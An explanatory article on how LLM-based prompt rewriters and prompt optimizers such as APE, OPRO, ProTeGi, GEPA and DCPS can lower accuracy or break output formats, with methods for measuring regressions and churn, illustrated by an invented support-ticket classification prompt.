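# When Language Models Rewrite Prompts: How Accuracy Is Lost and How to Test for It

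## Prompts, pipelines and what counts as a regression

A prompt is the text that a person or program sends to a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to have it do a task. In a chat window, a prompt may be a single question. In software, it is usually a longer text that a developer writes once and the program sends again with each new input, such as a customer's message, a contract or a page of code. The developer steers the model through the wording of the prompt, without changing the model itself.

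Many developers now ask a language model to improve their prompts. Some paste in a prompt and ask for a better one. Others run a prompt optimizer, a program that has a model propose new prompts, scores them on examples and keeps the best. The new prompt tends to read well, but it can score lower than the original or break the code that reads the answers.

The most obvious reason to have a language model rewrite prompts is to save labour. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes writing prompts by hand as "labor-intensive and brittle", because small changes of wording can greatly alter a model's behaviour. *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the work is hard to scale across a large company because it needs people who know the subject. Prompts also have to be moved to new models when old ones are retired. At the software company Verint,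 which has over a dozen products that use language models, this happens roughly every 12 months, according to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026). *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that another company, Tursio, took a couple of months to move its prompts to a new model the first time, and that a set procedure cut this to a couple of weeks.

Most applications seem to get no such care. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) collected code changes on GitHub that moved applications off retired models. Kim estimates that 82% of these moves came after the model's shutdown date. Only about 8% of the changes in the collection edited a prompt.

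### What a prompt contains

The running example is an invented one: an online shop that sorts its support tickets with the following prompt.

```
You sort support tickets for an online shop.

Read the ticket and choose exactly one category:
- billing: invoices, prices, payment methods
- refund: the customer wants money back
- delivery: late, lost or damaged parcels
- account: login, passwords, account security
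- other: anything else

Rules:
1. If the customer asks for money back, choose refund, even if
   most of the ticket is about a parcel.
2. If the customer reports a charge they do not recognise,
   choose account, not billing.

Examples:
Ticket: My parcel was due on Monday and it still isn't here.
{"category": "delivery"}

Ticket: The lamp arrived broken. I don't want another one, just
give me my money back.
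{"category": "refund"}

Ticket: Can you put my company's name on the invoice?
{"category": "billing"}

Reply with one JSON object in exactly this form and nothing else:
{"category": "<category>"}

Ticket:
{ticket_text}
```

Most of the ticket prompt's parts are standard. Mao, He and Chen (2025), in *From Prompts to Templates*, extracted 2,163 prompt templates from open-source applications and had a language model label their parts. They used seven kinds of part, and the ticket prompt has six of them. Human checkers agreed with 86% of the labels in a sample, so the shares below are approximate.

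| Part | In the ticket prompt | Share of templates |
|---|---|---|
| Task statement | "Read the ticket and choose exactly one category" | 86.7% |
| Background | The list of what each category covers | 56.2% |
| Output format | The JSON form near the end | 39.7% |
| Rules and restrictions | The two numbered rules | 35.7% |
| Role | "You sort support tickets for an online shop" | 28.4% |
| Steps to follow | None | 27.5% |
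| Examples | Three tickets with their answers | 19.9% |

The last line is the input slot, which programmers call a placeholder. The program replaces it with the text of the ticket before sending the prompt to the model. About half of the templates Mao and colleagues studied had a slot for a main text like this.

The two rules look minor, but rule 2 exists because in this shop the account team deals with card fraud and the billing team does not, and nothing in the prompt explains that. It is a load-bearing detail, meaning a part whose removal or rewording lowers performance, whether or not it looks important. Real prompts collect rules over time. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 changed prompts in 243 software projects and found that additions made up 30.1% of the edits and removals only 8.8%. Developers edited instructions and restrictions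 most. Only 21.9% of the commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to a change, mentioned the prompt, so whoever revises it later, person or model, often has to guess why a line is there.

### Pipelines and the output contract

A pipeline is a series of steps in which the output of one becomes the input of the next. Some steps are ordinary code and some are calls to a language model. The terms for these systems vary. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) uses "compound AI systems" as its main term and treats "language model pipelines" and "language model programs" as near-synonyms.

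In the invented shop, a program puts the ticket into the slot, sends the prompt and reads the reply as JSON, a text format of named fields that most programming languages can parse. The program looks up the value of `category` in a table with five entries and passes the ticket to the matching team. If the value is `refund`, a second language model drafts a reply for the refund team to check. If the program cannot parse the reply, or the category is not in the table, it sends the ticket to a tray that somebody empties once a day.

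A person would understand "This looks like a refund request", or the label `Refunds` where the table has `refund`, but the program fails on both. The output contract is the form of output that the next program or model relies on. In the ticket prompt, the final instruction, the spelling of the category names and the three examples all help keep the output in that form.

Small phrases can matter a lot, even one like "and nothing else", which an editor tends to cut as redundant. Mao and colleagues took 15 filled-in prompts that asked for JSON and added a sentence forbidding any other text. The share of replies without extra text rose from 40% to 100% with Llama 3 70B, and from 87% to 100% with GPT-4o. About a sixth of the Llama replies were still wrapped in code-block marks, which the researchers accepted but a strict parser would reject. Both models are now old, and 15 prompts is a small test.

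A broken contract does not always produce an error message. Anthropic's developer guide *Ticket routing* contains a real classifier much like the invented one, but with tags around the answer instead of JSON. Its code searches the reply for the tag that holds the customer's intent, and if the tag is missing, it returns an empty string and continues. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) treats this as a general weakness: a prompt template depends on assumptions about the format of another model's output, but no file declares them, and when one fails the system keeps running and returns plausible results.

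Some teams do check output format. Verint's question-answering product needs replies in XML, another structured format, so Casey and colleagues dropped two candidate models that could not produce it consistently. A third model had a similar problem until they added examples of correct output to its prompt.

### Rewriter, target model and scorer

Changing a prompt and measuring the effect requires a rewriter, a target model and a scorer. The rewriter is the language model that writes the new version of the prompt. The target model carries out the task under that prompt, which in the shop means sorting the tickets. The scorer compares the target model's outputs with the right answers and calculates a score using a rule called the metric. For the ticket prompt, the scorer can be a few lines of code that parse the reply and check its category against the one a staff member chose.

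Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, kept the jobs mostly separate. They used GPT-5 as the rewriter (their "optimizer") and two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, as targets (their "solvers"). On a legal task, the scorer was code that looked for a line with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No" and ignored the reasoning before it. On a privacy task, where answers vary too much for that, GPT-5 also judged their quality. OpenAI plans to shut down all three models between 11 December 2026 and 14 January 2027, so anyone who built on those prompts will soon need to retest them on another model.

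The same model can both rewrite prompts and run them, as GPT-4o-mini did in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026). A prompt can also be rewritten without a scorer. *Talk Less, Call Right* (2025) describes a trial in which Claude Sonnet 4 received only a prompt and an instruction to improve it. The researchers used its reply as the new prompt and evaluated it only afterwards. In a second trial, GPT-4o-mini ran the prompt on examples, an evaluator marked the answers, another component turned the marks into written criticism, and the rewriter used that criticism to revise the prompt.

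The separation matters because a rewriter can produce a prompt that looks excellent without having sorted a single ticket. Whether the prompt works depends on the target model, and how well the score measures this depends on the scorer.

### Recoveries, regressions, net change and churn

Suppose the shop runs the original prompt and a new one on the same labelled tickets. Some tickets come out right both times and some wrong both times. A ticket that was wrong under the original prompt and is right under the new one is a recovery. A ticket that was right and is now wrong is a regression. (People also use "regression" for a whole prompt, when its score falls.) Mitra and Mahmud write $R$ for the recoveries and $G$ for the regressions, and from the two counts they get the net change $N$ and the churn $C$:

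$$N = R - G, \qquad C = R + G$$

On a test of $n$ items, accuracy changes by $N/n$. This reflects only the net change $N$, because each recovery cancels out one regression.

For example, the original prompt might get 80 of 100 tickets right. One revision fixes two tickets and breaks none, while another fixes ten and breaks eight. Both reach 82% accuracy, a net change of 2, but the churn is 2 for the first revision and 18 for the second. If the eight broken tickets all report charges that the customer does not recognise, the second revision raises accuracy but sends the shop's fraud cases to the wrong team.

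Real revisions behave like this fairly often. Mitra and Mahmud tested nine combinations of task and target model, and in five of them the churn was at least five times the size of the net change. Four of the nine show the range:

| Task | Target model | Items | R | G | N | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this courtroom statement hearsay? | GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −1 | 17 |
| Exam questions in six subjects | GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +8 | 54 |
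| Following checkable instructions | GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +10 | 14 |
| Removing private details from a request | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +10 | 10 |

On the hearsay task, more than a third of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but accuracy fell only from 71.4% to 69.4% because most of these changes cancelled out. On the privacy task, accuracy rose, and the gain fully describes the prompt's effect.

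How much room a new prompt has to do good or harm depends on where it starts. *Rethinking Video Agents* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about videos, puts the same bookkeeping into rates. Let $a$ be the accuracy at the start, $r$ the share of wrong answers that the change fixes and $d$ the share of right answers that it breaks. Then

$$\Delta A = (1 - a)\,r - a\,d$$

If $a$ is 90%, a prompt that fixes 45% of the errors and breaks 5% of the correct answers leaves accuracy unchanged, since 0.1 × 0.45 and 0.9 × 0.05 are both 0.045. If $a$ is 50%, the same rates add 20 percentage points.

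Not everyone agrees that one broken item should count as a failure. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) kept prompts fixed while switching between OpenAI's 2022 and 2023 models. About 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. Even when an update raised overall accuracy, it broke at least one correct answer 87.9% of the time. The researchers argue that with so many flips, a test that fails on any single item is unworkable, but that overall accuracy is too coarse. They suggest testing slices, which are groups of similar items. Their data support this fairly well. On a set of GitHub discussions, 90% of the regressions were in toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set. For the ticket shop, a slice might be all tickets about unrecognised charges.

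Outcomes can also flip when the prompt stays the same. When Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt on the same 42 items, one outcome changed. On 30 competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini solved four in one run and three in the next with the same prompt. The change between two runs of an identical prompt is the noise floor, and on sets this small a single regression may be only noise.

### Training, validation and held-out test sets

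All these counts depend on which tickets the shop uses, so people who optimize prompts divide their labelled examples into separate sets. The rewriter sees failures from the training set and tries to fix them. People then use the validation set to choose between candidate prompts, and only after that use the held-out test set to measure how well the chosen prompt performs.

*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* follows this scheme closely, with half of the optimization examples used for training and half for validation. Mitra and Mahmud depart from it slightly because, from the second round, their rewriter also receives a record of which validation items the last edit fixed or broke. They therefore treat validation scores as a measure of tuning and rely on the test set for everything else.

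A side experiment on the hearsay task tested what happens when the rewriter can see the test items. The original prompt scored 44 out of 64. An optimized prompt scored 47 when the test items were hidden from the rewriter and 61 (95.3%) when the rewriter received them as feedback.

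## How prompt optimizers propose and select new prompts

A prompt optimizer looks for the prompt with the highest score, and it has a limited number of trials in which to find it. One trial, or rollout, means running the system on one input under one prompt and scoring the output. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, state the problem for a whole pipeline. With the fixed model weights left out of the notation, it reads

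$$\Pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\mu(\Phi(x;\Pi),\,m)\big] \quad \text{subject to rollouts} \le B$$

Here $\Phi$ is the pipeline and $\Pi$ denotes its prompts. Each input $x$ comes with $m$, the information needed to score the output, such as the correct answer. The metric $\mu$ gives a score between 0 and 1, $\mathcal{T}$ is the distribution of inputs the system will receive, and $B$ is the budget. For the ticket prompt, $\mu$ is 1 if the category is correct and 0 otherwise, so the expectation is the accuracy on all the tickets the shop will receive.

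Nobody can calculate that expectation, because most of those tickets have not arrived yet. The optimizer instead maximizes the average over the labelled tickets it has, and the shop has to hope that this average is close to the expectation. There is also no formula for which change of wording would raise the score. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) stated much the same problem without the budget. They therefore treated the target model as a black box. Their method generates an instruction, runs it and checks the score.

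### The loop that most optimizers share

*Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search*, a survey by Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes the few steps that most methods repeat. In the ticket shop, the program might start a round by drawing a few labelled tickets, often ones that the current prompt sorted wrongly. The rewriter receives them, usually with the current prompt, and writes a new version. The target model sorts the validation tickets using the new prompt, the scorer marks the results, and the program keeps the new prompt or discards it. The rounds stop when the budget runs out or the score stops rising.

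Scoring uses nearly all of the budget. Scoring 20 proposals on 50 tickets each takes 1,000 rollouts, while generating them takes only 20 calls to the rewriter, so several methods are designed in large part to drop weak candidates early.

Otherwise the methods differ mainly in what they show the rewriter and how much they let it change.

### Methods from 2022 to 2024

In Zhou and colleagues' method, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), the rewriter infers an instruction from a handful of inputs and their correct outputs, without a starting prompt. The main experiments use five such pairs. Cui and colleagues print a typical template for this, which describes a friend receiving an instruction, lists the friend's answers, and ends with "The instruction was:".

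APE collects many such guesses, scores them all on a small sample and runs further rollouts only on the promising ones. On 24 simple language tasks, the winning instructions did at least as well as human-written ones. Zhou and colleagues also tried having the model write variations on the best guesses over several rounds. The pool improved overall, but the top instruction mostly stayed the same, so they left this step off by default.

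*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, which shows the rewriter the 20 best prompts so far with their accuracies, in ascending order, along with three training examples. It then asks for a new text that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible. OPRO doesn't tell the rewriter which items each prompt failed on. The rewriter usually writes a sentence or two, which the program inserts at a fixed place next to the question.

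On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, OPRO found the prompt "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." Google's PaLM 2-L scored 80.2% with it, against 71.8% with the well-known "Let's think step by step." Giving the rewriter a history of earlier prompts seems to have helped, because when Yang and colleagues had it produce 50 prompts at once without that history, none beat the starting prompt.

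*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProTeGi, a method that gives the rewriting model possible reasons for a prompt's errors instead of scores. ProTeGi runs the current prompt on 64 training items and collects the errors. A model receives the prompt with four errors at a time and describes what in the prompt might have caused them. A second call edits the prompt to fix the problem described, and a third paraphrases the result to produce more variants. Pryzant and colleagues call the written criticism a gradient, after the quantity that gives the direction in which to adjust a neural network during training, though researchers disagree about how close the analogy is.

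The number of candidates grows quickly under this scheme, so ProTeGi keeps only four prompts after each round. It picks them with a bandit algorithm, a procedure for finding the best of several options in few tries. Some versions test the stronger candidates on more items, and others drop the weakest candidate after each phase. On four classification tasks, ProTeGi improved on the original prompt by 15.3% on average. Feedback alone did not guarantee improvement, however. AutoGPT, an open-source agent that directs its own feedback loop, received the same number of examples and errors, but after six rounds its prompts scored below the original on two of the four tasks.

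*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extended written criticism to chains of model calls. In the simplest case, one call answers a question and another evaluates the answer. TextGrad then works backwards from the evaluation. A model first describes how the answer should improve, then uses the prompt, the answer and that criticism to describe how the prompt should improve. A last call uses this second criticism to rewrite the prompt, and may change every line. In a longer pipeline, the criticism passes back through each step.

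*EvoPrompt* (2023) uses an evolutionary method in which a language model (the rewriter) creates new prompts from a population of existing ones. In one version, the rewriter combines two parent prompts (crossover) and then alters the result (mutation). In another, it lists the differences between two prompts, rewords them, inserts them into the best prompt so far and combines the result with one more prompt. *Bandit-Based Prompt Design Strategy Selection Improves Prompt Optimizers* (2025) reprints the template, whose sample mutation turns "simpler text" into "easier language". The rewriter sees the parent prompts but no scores, errors or examples from the task.

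EvoPrompt can lower accuracy when its starting prompts don't describe the task. Yang and colleagues started it on GSM8K from two generic prompts, "Let's solve the problem." and "Here is the answer.", and both versions of EvoPrompt lowered accuracy. In a test about sports, where the starting prompts named the task, one version found better prompts. Yang and colleagues explain that a rewriter given only "Here is the answer." has no information showing that the task is arithmetic. This is plausible, though they were testing a rival to their own method.

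According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025), PromptBreeder can also have the model generate the instructions the rewriter follows to mutate a prompt. *ReflectivePrompt* (2025) lists five classes of mutation in PromptBreeder, one of which reconstructs a prompt from a correct output, much as APE does.

All of these methods mainly change instructions. MIPROv2, which Opsahl-Ong and colleagues published in 2024, also chooses the worked examples. It is part of DSPy, a programming framework for pipelines of model calls. MIPROv2 first runs the pipeline and saves successful runs as possible examples, while a rewriter proposes instructions. It then searches through combinations of the two. In the setting that Agrawal and colleagues used, it had 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples for each prompt, which makes 324 combinations for one prompt and about 105,000 for a pipeline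 with two. That is far too many to try them all, so MIPROv2 scores some, fits a statistical model of which choices do well, and uses it to pick the next ones to score. In the ticket prompt, such a search could replace all three examples, including the broken lamp that illustrates rule 1.

### GEPA: reflection and a pool of specialists

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, combines written criticism with an evolving pool of prompts. It uses one set of labelled examples for feedback and another for validation, and it starts with a pool that contains only the original prompts. It then repeats the following steps until the rollouts run out:

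1. Draw a parent from the pool.
2. Run the pipeline on three feedback examples and record the trace: what each step received, how the model reasoned and what it produced. Add any text that came out of the scoring, such as an error message or a list of failed requirements.
3. Give the rewriter one of the parent's prompts, with the traces, scores and feedback. The rewriter reflects on what went wrong and writes a new version. (In a pipeline with several prompts, they take turns.)
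4. Run the new version on the same three examples. If the average score does not rise, discard it.
5. If it does rise, add the new version to the pool and score it on the whole validation set.

At the end, GEPA returns the member of the pool with the highest validation average.

An optimizer that always builds on its best prompt tends to get stuck improving that one, so GEPA draws parents from a wider set. For each validation item, it finds the highest score that any prompt in the pool has reached, and it treats every prompt with that score as a possible parent. It drops a prompt if another has the top score on all the same items and on others too. The remaining prompts form a Pareto pool, a set of options none of which beats another on every count. GEPA draws from this pool at random, with better odds for prompts that have the top score on more items. In the ticket shop, a prompt that handles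 unrecognised charges well but muddles parcels could stay in the pool, and a prompt derived from it might handle both well.

In Agrawal and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this rule led to an average score of 61.28 across four tasks, compared with 54.89 when always choosing the best prompt.

GEPA instructs its rewriter to include "all niche and domain specific factual information about the task", because the target model may not have that information later. This helps explain why GEPA's prompts are long and detailed. For example, it turned a one-line prompt asking for a search query into a page of advice with headings and a worked example about the population of Madeira.

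A variant of GEPA also merges prompts. It takes two members of the pool that share an ancestor, with improvements to different steps of the pipeline, and combines the improved steps.

In the version of their paper presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2026) compare GEPA with MIPROv2 and with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the target model's weights instead of its prompts. Across six tasks, GEPA beat GRPO by 6 percentage points on average and by up to 19, with as few as one thirty-fifth of the rollouts. They report that GEPA beat MIPROv2 by more than 10 points, and by 12 on the AIME 2025 competition mathematics problems.

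The gains were uneven, as the results for Qwen3-8B on four of the tasks show. HotpotQA contains questions whose answers are spread over several Wikipedia articles, and HoVer requires finding the articles that bear on a claim. IFBench tests whether a model follows exact instructions, such as using a word at least three times. PUPA is the privacy task from the previous section, in which the system must get help from an outside model without leaking personal details.

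| | Original | MIPROv2 | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 55.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 64.33 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 36.22 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 28.23 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 47.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 51.67 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 81.55 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 86.26 |
| **Mean** | 48.85 | 55.11 | 51.14 | 61.28 | 57.62 |

GEPA's average lead over MIPROv2 is 6.2 points here and 7.3 with GPT-4.1 mini on the same tasks, so the headline figure of 10 points reflects its better results. On IFBench, only plain GEPA scored higher than the original prompts. The IFBench test set contains kinds of instruction that do not occur in the training data, which makes lessons from training hard to apply. Merging lowered GEPA's IFBench score by more than 10 points with Qwen3-8B but raised it by 3 with GPT-4.1 mini.

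### Where a worse prompt can enter

Accuracy can be lost when the rewriter proposes a new prompt. Yang and colleagues describe a run on a puzzle about when a person could have visited a place. With no instruction, the target model got 64% of the training items right. At the second step, the rewriter proposed a sensible-looking instruction to find the times when nobody saw the person doing anything else, then check whether the place was open. Accuracy under this instruction was 42%. A proposal at step 18 reached 54%, and it took until step 41 for one to reach 72%. A search can tolerate bad proposals because it scores each one. A developer who asks once for a better prompt and pastes in the answer may use a worse prompt without knowing it.

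An optimizer can also accept a bad prompt because the metric does not measure what is wrong with it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues show a prompt for a counting task whose score TextGrad raised from 77.8% to 91.9%. The original prompt required the last line of the response to have the form "Answer:" followed by a number. The new one requires only that the final answer be "clearly indicated" in that form. The scorer could evidently still read the answers, but a program that reads only the last line depends on the instruction that was removed. TextGrad lets developers state such requirements as constraints on the rewriter, but they have to think of them beforehand.

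A small validation set can miss the cases that a rule was written for. Suppose one ticket in 50 reports a charge that the customer does not recognise. A random validation set of 50 tickets has a 36% chance of containing none of these, and in that case deleting rule 2 does not lower the validation score. In a small sample, chance can also determine which candidate scores higher, a risk GEPA takes when it admits an edit based on three examples.

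The sample has to match the real setting in other ways too. Zhou and colleagues selected instructions by how well they worked without examples in the prompt. When they added examples after the instruction, as developers often do, accuracy fell on three of the 24 tasks. They suspect the instructions had overfitted to prompts without examples.

Finally, the acceptance rule may drop the original prompt before the final selection. GEPA keeps the original in the pool to the end, so the prompt it returns cannot have a lower validation average than the original, although it can still do worse on new items. In ProTeGi's published pseudocode, each round passes on only edited and paraphrased prompts, so the original drops out after the first round even if it was better than all of them. This is easy to fix by scoring the original on the same items as the finalists and keeping it unless one of them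 scores higher.

### What is left without reflection and evolution

Prompt optimizers have so many components that it is hard to tell which ones produce the gains. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, tried to find out by removing most of them. The control, Demonstration-Conditioned Prompt Search (DCPS), is essentially APE used as a baseline. Each round, DCPS shows the rewriter a few randomly chosen training examples, has it write a prompt and scores that prompt on a fixed set of 15 to 50 validation items. It keeps the prompt if it beats the best so far. DCPS never shows the rewriter a trace, a criticism or an earlier prompt.

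Chen compared DCPS with GEPA and MIPROv2 on six tasks, using the same model as rewriter and target. The results with GPT-4.1 mini are below, with rollouts and costs given as averages per task.

| | Original | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA with merging | DCPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.10 | 55.00 | 65.00 | 63.33 | 59.00 |
| IFBench | 48.13 | 51.19 | 49.83 | 49.49 | 51.53 |
| HoVer | 40.33 | 47.33 | 49.67 | 49.00 | 54.67 |
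| PUPA | 80.81 | 83.59 | 90.10 | 93.52 | 94.09 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.00 | 46.67 | 48.00 | 46.67 | 48.00 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.80 | 57.30 | 64.21 | 61.14 | 59.52 |
| **Mean** | 50.20 | 56.85 | 61.14 | 60.53 | 61.14 |
| **Rollouts** | – | 3,936 | 3,936 | 3,936 | 1,761 |
| **Cost** | $0.43 | $10.84 | $11.34 | $9.63 | $7.70 |

DCPS and GEPA tied at 61.14, but DCPS used 55% fewer rollouts and cost 32% less. With Qwen3-8B, GEPA scored slightly higher than DCPS, 62.46 to 62.05. In Chen's runs, GEPA led MIPROv2 on AIME 2025 by 1.3 points with either model, compared with its published lead of 12 points.

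The tie depends on which DCPS runs the table reports. Most used between 320 and 1,020 rollouts, but on HoVer, Chen's first run used 620 and scored only 45.67. The table reports a later run with 7,068 rollouts, about as many as GEPA had. With the first run's score, DCPS's mean would have been 59.6, with an average of under 700 rollouts. On HotpotQA, the table instead reports the smaller run's score of 59.00, although a run with 6,120 rollouts scored 63.67. Each score also comes from a single run, and Chen does not treat the ranking as statistically settled.

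Even so, a method that uses no information about why a prompt failed recovered most of the gains. This is consistent with APE's early finding that further rounds of search added little, but not with Yang and colleagues' failure to find anything better among 50 prompts written at once. One difference is that DCPS draws new examples for every proposal, and another may be the models that rewrite the prompts. Chen suggests that capable models have already learned a good deal about writing prompts, though the audit did not test this.

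The tasks where GEPA kept its lead all need several steps of reasoning or retrieval. It was 6 points ahead on HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 mini, about 5 ahead on LiveBench-Math with both models, and 4 ahead on AIME 2025 with Qwen3-8B. Traces plausibly explain the lead because they can show which step went wrong, but Chen did not separate their effect from that of the rest of GEPA's method. DCPS did best on tasks where a short, clear rule helps a lot. On PUPA with GPT-4.1 mini, it scored 94.09 with 1,459 characters of prompts, while GEPA scored 90.10 with 6,074. Chen attributes the difference to special cases that GEPA had drawn from its traces and that did not generalize to the test items.

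Chen found a similar split in StablePrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to train the rewriter itself. When Chen froze the rewriter and kept the rest of the method, text classification scores stayed within half a point of the trained version's, at about a third of the cost. The trained version still scored 2.3 points higher on open-ended generation tasks and 1.8 points higher on exam questions. It also led by 4.4 points at first on a set of tasks that require working out an instruction from examples, but the frozen version caught up when Chen ran its search for longer.

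According to DCPS's pseudocode for pipelines, the search starts with no prompt and accepts the first proposal whatever its score, so it never compares proposals with the original prompt. Even so, none of the 12 DCPS results fell below the original prompt's score, although the margin on LiveBench-Math with Qwen3-8B was only 0.07 points.

With Qwen3-8B, two of the more elaborate optimizers lowered scores. MIPROv2 lowered the PUPA score from 81.55 to 78.67. GEPA with merging lowered the IFBench score from 38.61 to 29.08, a drop close to the one Agrawal and colleagues reported. Chen concludes that merging prompts can be unstable on tasks with strict formats.

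## Rewriting without a score: prompt improvers, query rewriters and machine-written agent instructions

A prompt optimizer needs labelled examples and a scorer. Many developers have neither, so they paste their prompt into a tool, ask for a better version and start using it. Other systems automatically rewrite text such as search queries and image requests, and the user may never see the new wording. In all these cases, the rewriter produces only one version, and nobody measures whether the target model does better with it.

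### How prompt improvers work

A prompt improver gives the rewriter a prompt and fixed, general instructions for improving prompts. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases its meta prompt for prompt optimization* reprints one such set from OpenAI. It calls for clear and specific language, reasoning steps before conclusions, Markdown formatting and a suitable output format. The rewriter is also supposed to make minimal changes and keep as much of the user's content as possible.

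Anthropic's *Prompt improver* describes four steps in which Claude finds the examples in the prompt, drafts a new template with sections and XML tags, adds instructions to reason step by step, and rewrites the examples to show this reasoning. Users can also describe what is wrong with the current outputs and supply sample inputs with ideal answers, but both are optional. The tool described in Google Cloud's *Zero-shot optimizer* works from the prompt alone and returns a list of its edits with the guideline behind each one. Of the two edits in the documentation's sample output, one adds a role and the other deletes a "redundant explanation".

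These steps all produce text, but none of them runs the old and new prompts on the same inputs to compare the answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic adds Claude-powered prompt optimizer to its AI development console* noted this gap when the tool came out in November 2024. The new prompts can be better. Maginative's *Anthropic Launches Tool to Help You Write Better Prompts for Claude* reports a 30% accuracy increase on a classification task and summaries that always kept to the required word count. An increase that large presumably requires an original prompt with a lot of room for improvement.

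OpenAI also had a version that used data. According to OpenAI's *Prompt optimizer*, it needed at least three examples with responses, each with a human annotation or an automatic grade. OpenAI scheduled it to shut down on 30 November 2026, along with the rest of its evaluation platform. The shutdown notice does not cover the simpler version, which rewrites a developer's prompt "according to current best practices". The documentation describes the tool as generally giving "a strict improvement", but warns that the new prompt may do worse on specific inputs. OpenAI therefore tells developers to evaluate every optimized prompt before using it in production. Anthropic's *Prompting tools* also points users to an evaluation tool for testing improved prompts.

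An improver that receives only the ticket prompt lacks most of what the shop knows. It has no record of the fraud reports that went to the wrong team before somebody wrote rule 2, so the rule looks like a mistake, since an unrecognised charge sounds like a billing matter. The improver also cannot inspect the program that reads the replies. Each example in the ticket prompt ends in a single line of JSON, and Anthropic's last step would add reasoning before that line. The target model would probably copy the pattern. It might choose better categories, but the program accepts only JSON and would send every ticket answered this way to the tray. A developer who thinks of this can prevent it by mentioning the parser in the feedback box.

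### Rewriting search queries

Many applications search a collection of documents before the model answers, and some first have a language model rewrite the user's query. Kotte (2026), in *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, measured how rewriting affects dense retrieval, which turns the query and every document into vectors (lists of numbers) and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's.

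Kotte used three public test collections. FiQA has 648 well-formed questions about personal finance and investing, SciFact has 300 scientific claims written by experts, and TREC-COVID has 50 queries about the pandemic, which people called by several names. Kotte instructed Ministral 8B, a small model, to rewrite each query to improve retrieval, "preserving the original intent while improving clarity and adding relevant context". Kotte gave it only the query, without any search results, then ran the original and rewritten queries through two retrievers, each with and without extra training on finance questions.

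The score was nDCG@10, which rewards a retriever for putting relevant documents near the top of the first ten results:

$$\text{nDCG@10} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $rel_i$ is the relevance of the document at position $i$, and $Z$ is the largest value the sum could have for that query, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

On FiQA, rewriting lowered nDCG@10 in all four retriever set-ups, by between 6.1% and 10.9%, with an average drop of 9.0%. On SciFact it made no real difference. On TREC-COVID the score rose by 5.1% on average, with gains in three of the four set-ups. The TREC-COVID result is much less certain because it rests on 50 queries, and its p-value of 0.024 is above the threshold of 0.017 that Kotte set to allow for testing three collections.

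The FiQA average conceals a lot of churn. With one retriever, 225 queries did worse after rewriting, 122 did better and 301 hardly changed.

Kotte attributes the losses to vocabulary drift, in which the rewriter replaces the user's words with near-synonyms that the relevant documents do not use. For example, it changed "Is it possible to transfer stock into my Roth IRA?" (a US retirement account) to "How can I rollover stock into my Roth IRA?" The relevant document mentions only transfers, and the score fell from 1 to 0. The rewriter also changed "homework" on stocks to "independent research", with the same result. Sometimes it invented a context, as when it turned a personal finance question about "taking over payments" into one about e-commerce platforms.

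On TREC-COVID, the same behavior often helped. The documents mostly use "COVID-19", so when the rewriter replaced "2019-nCOV" with that name in a question about biomarkers, the score rose from 0.32 to 0.87.

To test the explanation, Kotte calculated the share of a query's distinct words that appear anywhere in its relevant documents:

$$\text{VOR}(q) = \frac{|W(q)\cap W(D_q)|}{|W(q)|}$$

$W(q)$ is the set of words in the query and $W(D_q)$ is the set of words in its relevant documents. On FiQA, this overlap fell from 0.564 to 0.550, a small but statistically significant drop. On TREC-COVID, it started at 0.978 and barely changed, so a change in overlap cannot explain the gains there.

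Kotte therefore added a measure that divides each new word's frequency in the collection by that of the word it replaced. Kotte highlights a mean ratio of 1,153 for the TREC-COVID queries that improved, against 2.7 for those that got worse. A few extreme swaps, such as "2019-nCOV" to "COVID-19", account for most of that difference. The medians are closer, at 2.54 and 1.99, and queries that neither improved nor got worse had a higher median than either group, at 2.81. The FiQA medians fit the theory better, at 1.68 for improved queries and 1.01 for worse ones. The individual examples are quite convincing evidence that vocabulary drift caused some large losses, but the statistics only modestly support it as the general explanation.

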